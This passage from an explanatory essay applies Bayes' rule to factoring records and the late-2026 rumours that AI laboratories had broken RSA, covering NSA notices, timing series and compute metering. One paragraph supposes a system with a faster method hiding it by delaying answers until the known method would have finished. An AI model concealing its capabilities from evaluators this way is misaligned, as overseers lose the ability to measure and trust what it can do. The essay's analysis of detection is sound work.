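If we scale up the RSA-250 run, RSA-260 should have taken about 7,000 core-years on the older processors and RSA-896 about 18,000. One GPU therefore did the work of roughly 520 of those cores in Lu's run and 600 in Weis's. These figures are close, as we would expect if both teams ran the same method on similar chips.

### Three explanations for one answer

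Before Lu explained the method, someone could have considered three explanations for the answer: the number field sieve with more resources, a new classical algorithm, or a quantum computer. We can use *Bayes' rule* to calculate how much the answer should change our confidence in each. We multiply each explanation's probability before the answer appeared (its *prior*) by the chance of getting that answer if the explanation were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

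The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The prior for a quantum computer is low because one would be hard to build unnoticed. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* notes that the largest array of qubits, at the California Institute of Technology, holds 6,100 atoms and is not a working computer for such calculations.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of factoring RSA-260 | Probability after seeing its factors | Chance of factoring a 2,048-bit number | Probability after seeing those factors |
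|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known method, more resources | 98% | 50% | 96% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2.4 million |
| New classical algorithm | 1.9% | 100% | 3.7% | 10% | 79% |
| Quantum computer | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 50% | 21% |

The factors of RSA-260 are only weak evidence that a system used an unknown method, because the known method could easily have produced them. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would practically rule out the known method. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 10^10 times as much work as RSA-260. At Lu's cost, that would be about four quadrillion dollars, more than 30 times the world's yearly economic output. Ten million GPUs would need about 13,000 years, or 1,300 years with another tenfold improvement in the software.

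But the 2,048-bit answer would not show which of the other two explanations was right. The split between 79% and 21% comes mostly from the priors, and someone who started with more confidence in secret quantum computers would end with more. A fourth possibility is that the poster got the primes without factoring the number, either by stealing them or by noticing that a faulty program had chosen them badly. If we give this a prior of 0.1% and assume it would always produce the factors, its probability rises to about 29%. A tester can nearly rule this out by making several new numbers from random primes, keeping the primes secret, and asking for the factors of every number.

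### When an answer can reveal a new method

A general limit follows from Bayes' rule. Let E be the answer. Seeing it multiplies the odds of a new method against the known one by

P(E if the system has a new method) / P(E if it has only the known method).

The numerator of this fraction can't exceed 1, so the answer can multiply the odds of a new method by at most 1 divided by the chance that the known method would have produced it. If that chance was one half, the odds can at most double. If the prior probability of a new method was 2%, the known method's chance would have to be about 2% or less before the answer could make a new method as likely as not. An answer is therefore strong evidence of a new method only if the known method was very unlikely to produce it with the resources the system plausibly had.

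Those resources depend on who gives the answer. By the formula above, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 78 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, or about $32 million at Lu's cost. If a small company posted the factors of such a number, and outsiders thought it had a 5% chance of being able to spend that much, the probability of a new method could rise from 2% to 29%. If the company was instead a large AI company with a 50% chance of being able to spend that much, the probability would rise only to about 4%. Weis has pointed out that owners of large data centres are increasingly able to attack 1,024-bit keys.

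Guesses about a system's computing power are very uncertain for the same reason. An outsider who knew only the 2020 results would have estimated that RSA-260 needed 7,000 core-years. Scientific American reported that, according to another Cognition engineer, the work may have taken at least seven months. Completing 7,000 core-years of work in seven months would take about 12,000 cores, while completing it in two weeks would take about 180,000. Lu actually used an average of about 350 GPUs. The factors contain no information about the time, the chips or the quality of the software, so any estimate of the machine's size depends on assumptions about all three.

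### What silence shows

The lack of a published answer is evidence too, but it is weak unless the system's owner would probably have published one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a laboratory has a fast factoring algorithm. If the laboratory would publish such a result 90% of the time, its silence lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If it would publish only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.9%, and if it would never publish, the chance stays at 1%.

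A laboratory's silence is the best evidence that it has no result when it would have no reason to hide one. A new theorem brings credit and does no harm, so a laboratory that has one will probably publish it soon. A practical way to break RSA-2048 would endanger banks and websites, so a responsible laboratory would keep it secret while others replaced their keys, and a dishonest one might keep it secret in order to use it. Outside experts normally need a few weeks to check a result, so a year of silence is better evidence than a few weeks that there is nothing to publish, unless the laboratory intends permanent secrecy.

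### The rumours of November 2026

On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in a blog comment that there were many rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had "Factoring in P", a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. He did not know how much to believe them. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) recounts that he later crossed the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. On 25 November Google Research published factoring results, but these concerned subexponential algorithms and did not break RSA.

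The claim grew stronger as it spread. On 28 November the app developer Franz Bruckhoff wrote on X of rumours that a laboratory had "cracked 2048-bit RSA", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). This is a much stronger claim than that a laboratory can factor in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow to use on real keys. The next day Elon Musk replied, "I've heard this from a few people."

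Suppose such a rumour would circulate in 90% of cases where a laboratory had the algorithm and 30% of cases where none did. Hearing it would triple the odds, so an outsider who had put the chance that a laboratory had the algorithm at 1% should have raised it to about 3%. Hearing a second person repeat the same rumour adds no evidence. Neither Musk nor Bruckhoff offered technical details or named a source, and several people may all have been repeating Aaronson's comment.

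The evidence that some cryptographic result existed was better. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that Aaronson wrote on 27 November of "specific information" about a coming breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking that would not immediately endanger systems in use. Two days later, cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group, partly to advise on how to disclose a broken code. Such a group would be useful after almost any serious finding, so its launch was weak evidence about RSA in particular. Some people saw more significance in it because Weis, an Anthropic employee, had shared the link. Weis replied that the group was independent of the company.

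A leak then revealed the coming paper's subject. Someone who had seen the paper posted a *hash* of its title, a short code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can turn back into the text. Freedom Bunker names the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi as the poster, while Zvi names Charles Hoskinson. People can still identify a hashed text if they can guess it, by computing the hash of each guess. On 30 November Michael Debono posted a title about lattices that had the same hash. The match proved that whoever posted the hash had known the title, but not that the paper's result was correct. Anthropic published its lattice papers that evening.

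The rumours were only partly a garbled account of the lattice work. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries to the government that affect the security of some encryption systems in use, which it did not name. Zvi explains that these were unpublished advances at both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. Before the NSA's statement, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the lattice work was the whole story, because one published result explained the rumours so well that it was easy to overlook the possibility of others.

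### Reading the official notices

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told agencies with national security systems to upgrade them, and to isolate and monitor any they could not fix immediately. A joint statement with two other US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That wording is consistent with an attack that is too expensive for most criminals, works on only a few systems, or is known only to its discoverers, and outsiders cannot tell which from the wording alone.

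The advice to upgrade was weak evidence of a new discovery, because the agencies had given similar advice before. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), NSA and two other agencies had already recommended that organisations prepare to replace codes that quantum computers could break. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), an executive order in June 2026 sought rules requiring federal contractors to follow the new standards by the end of 2030. On 27 October NIST had finalised a plan to discourage the vulnerable codes after 2030 and forbid them in its standards after 2035.

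The statement that companies had disclosed findings was much stronger evidence. An agency that had received no findings would have little reason to claim otherwise, and anyone at the companies could have contradicted it. A senior British official confirmed that there was a new, valid finding, but said there was no immediate threat and people need not worry about their bank accounts.

None of this showed that anyone could factor quickly. 路老闆 relays a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the flaws did not affect RSA. Some experts guessed that the flaws involved elliptic curves, which many websites use in place of RSA. On 3 December Google announced that from March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificates that depend on one common elliptic curve, but did not say whether this was related to the findings. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare,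 told a system administrator to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. This was cautious advice for planning upgrades, and he did not present it as a report of what had been broken. By 5 December no government, company or research team had announced a break of RSA-2048.

Denials can also carry information. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli jokingly claimed that there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can. OpenAI's Mark Chen denied it. If a company always denied false rumours, its silence about a rumour would suggest that it was true. A company with secrets to protect therefore has a reason to refuse comment on all rumours, including false ones. Outsiders then learn nothing from its refusals, which may still cause alarm. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's cybersecurity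 agency, called the laboratories' silence about RSA "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware.

A laboratory that could factor 2,048-bit numbers could prove it without revealing its method, by posting a factor of the 617-digit challenge number RSA-2048. A laboratory that could not factor such numbers would have no equally simple way to prove that it couldn't. It could publish its failed attempts, as the review group has asked laboratories to do, but outsiders would still have to trust that the list was complete.

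### Timing a series of harder problems

Testers who have access to a system can learn more by measuring how its running time grows. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored numbers of 59 to 110 digits with one program on one ordinary processor. The last column of the table gives the growth predicted by the formula e^√(ln n × ln ln n) for the quadratic sieve, the method behind the 1994 record.

| Digits | Running time | Growth from previous row | Predicted growth |
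|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 second | | |
| 79 | 1 minute 10 seconds | 70 times | 140 times |
| 100 | 1 hour 33 minutes | 80 times | 89 times |
| 110 | 13 hours 44 minutes | 8.9 times | 8.4 times |

The prediction fits well except in the second row, where rounding the first timing to a whole second makes the measured growth unreliable. A tester who knew nothing about the program could correctly guess that it used the quadratic sieve.

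Extending the series is much riskier. The formula predicts that the same program would need about 64 million years for RSA-260. As in the earlier puzzle of one score and two curves, steady growth of about 23% per digit fits the measurements almost as well, but it predicts tens of billions of years. Anyone free to choose another method could use the number field sieve, which would take about 7,000 core-years, far less than either prediction. The quadratic sieve is a sensible choice at 100 digits, but a good program switches to the number field sieve for larger numbers, and a series that stops before the switch can't reveal it.

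Factoring larger numbers is a better test. The number field sieve needs about 7.5 million times as many operations to factor a 1,024-bit number as a 512-bit one. Shor's algorithm needs only about eight times as many, because its operation count grows roughly with the cube of the number's length. A system whose running time rose only tenfold between those sizes could not be using any published classical method. Testers could not tell from this result whether the system used a quantum computer or a new polynomial-time classical algorithm, but they could then look for quantum hardware.

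Published factoring records can serve as a rough series, although the teams choose which results to announce. According to Schneier, the same team needed about 900 core-years for RSA-240 and later three times as much for RSA-250, compared with a predicted ratio of 2.7. RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as RSA-260, compared with a predicted 2.6. These ratios fit the number field sieve and would be very unusual for a polynomial-time method, which would need only slightly more work for each larger number.

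A system with a new, faster method could find each answer quickly and then wait until the known method would have finished, so ordinary timings are only weak evidence that it lacks one. Unusually fast answers are strong evidence of a better method, because no system can deliver an answer before finding it.

The series also measures only the task it contains. According to Schneier's blog entries tagged "RSA" (2026), the method for forging unpadded RSA signatures dates from 2007, although nobody carried it out on a 1,024-bit key until 2026. The method does not involve factoring, so a tester who timed only factoring during those years would not have detected it.

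### Metering computation and energy

Metering a machine's computation replaces guesses about its resources with a measurement, so evaluators can detect a new method from the answer to a smaller problem. Suppose a system factors a fresh 1,024-bit number while the meter records 10 GPU-years of work. The known method would need about 1,000 GPU-years with Lu's software. That hundredfold gap would be hard to explain without a better algorithm if both figures were for the same kind of chip. A tenfold gap would not prove much, because Lu gained about that much on sieving through engineering alone.

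Outside observers can make a similar check using energy consumption. If one GPU and its cooling draw a kilowatt, Lu's run used about 120 megawatt-hours. Factoring a 2,048-bit key with the known method would take 10^10 times as much, or about 40 years of the world's electricity supply, which nobody could hide. If the factors of such a key appeared without that consumption, the known method could not have produced them.

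Runs the size of Lu's are much easier to miss. On average, 350 GPUs would draw about a third of a megawatt, a small part of a large data centre's load. Commenters on Hacker News quote Lu as saying that the computation ran "at no marginal cost" on spare computing power. Purchase records and rental bills might therefore have shown no sign of it. One commenter objected that modern chips draw more power when working than when idle, so an electricity meter could still have recorded the difference.

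Meters have to cover all the machines a system can reach and all the relevant time, because the system could do the most demanding part of a calculation in advance or send it elsewhere over a network. Meters are least useful against the discovery people fear most, a much faster algorithm, because better algorithms use less computation. Someone could run a very fast factoring method on a laptop while every data centre meter showed normal activity. Metering can expose such a method only if its owner uses it on a metered machine to produce an answer that known methods would need more computation to produce.

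### Published methods and independent reproduction

Lu's account of 9 September named the method, the software and the computation used at each stage, which readers could not infer from the factors alone. Readers can check parts of such an account but must trust the rest. A team can publish a random sample of its relations, and anyone can quickly confirm that each one is valid. As far as anyone knows, already having the factors does not help to find relations, so a large collection of valid ones shows that somebody did the sieving. It does not show that the team lacks a faster method, because a laboratory with a secret algorithm could still pay $414,000 for a run of the number field sieve and publish every detail truthfully.

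Independent reproduction reduces the need for trust. Weis's result came from a different company ten days after Lu's account, and it was close to what Lu's costs would predict for a larger number. After that, it would have been hard to maintain that RSA-260 had needed a secret algorithm. But reproduction shows only that a method can produce the answer, not that the first system used it. An RSA number has the same two prime factors whichever method finds them. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, for example, factors numbers of the same kind on GPUs with a version of the quadratic sieve.

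Reproduction also takes time and money, and it works only for answers published in enough detail. The RSA-240 team, for example, could measure the improvement in its software only because it had the same kind of machines as an earlier team. Until the companies publish the findings that the NSA mentioned in December, outsiders cannot repeat the work, measure its cost or determine which codes it affects. They can only decide how far to trust the few people who have seen it.
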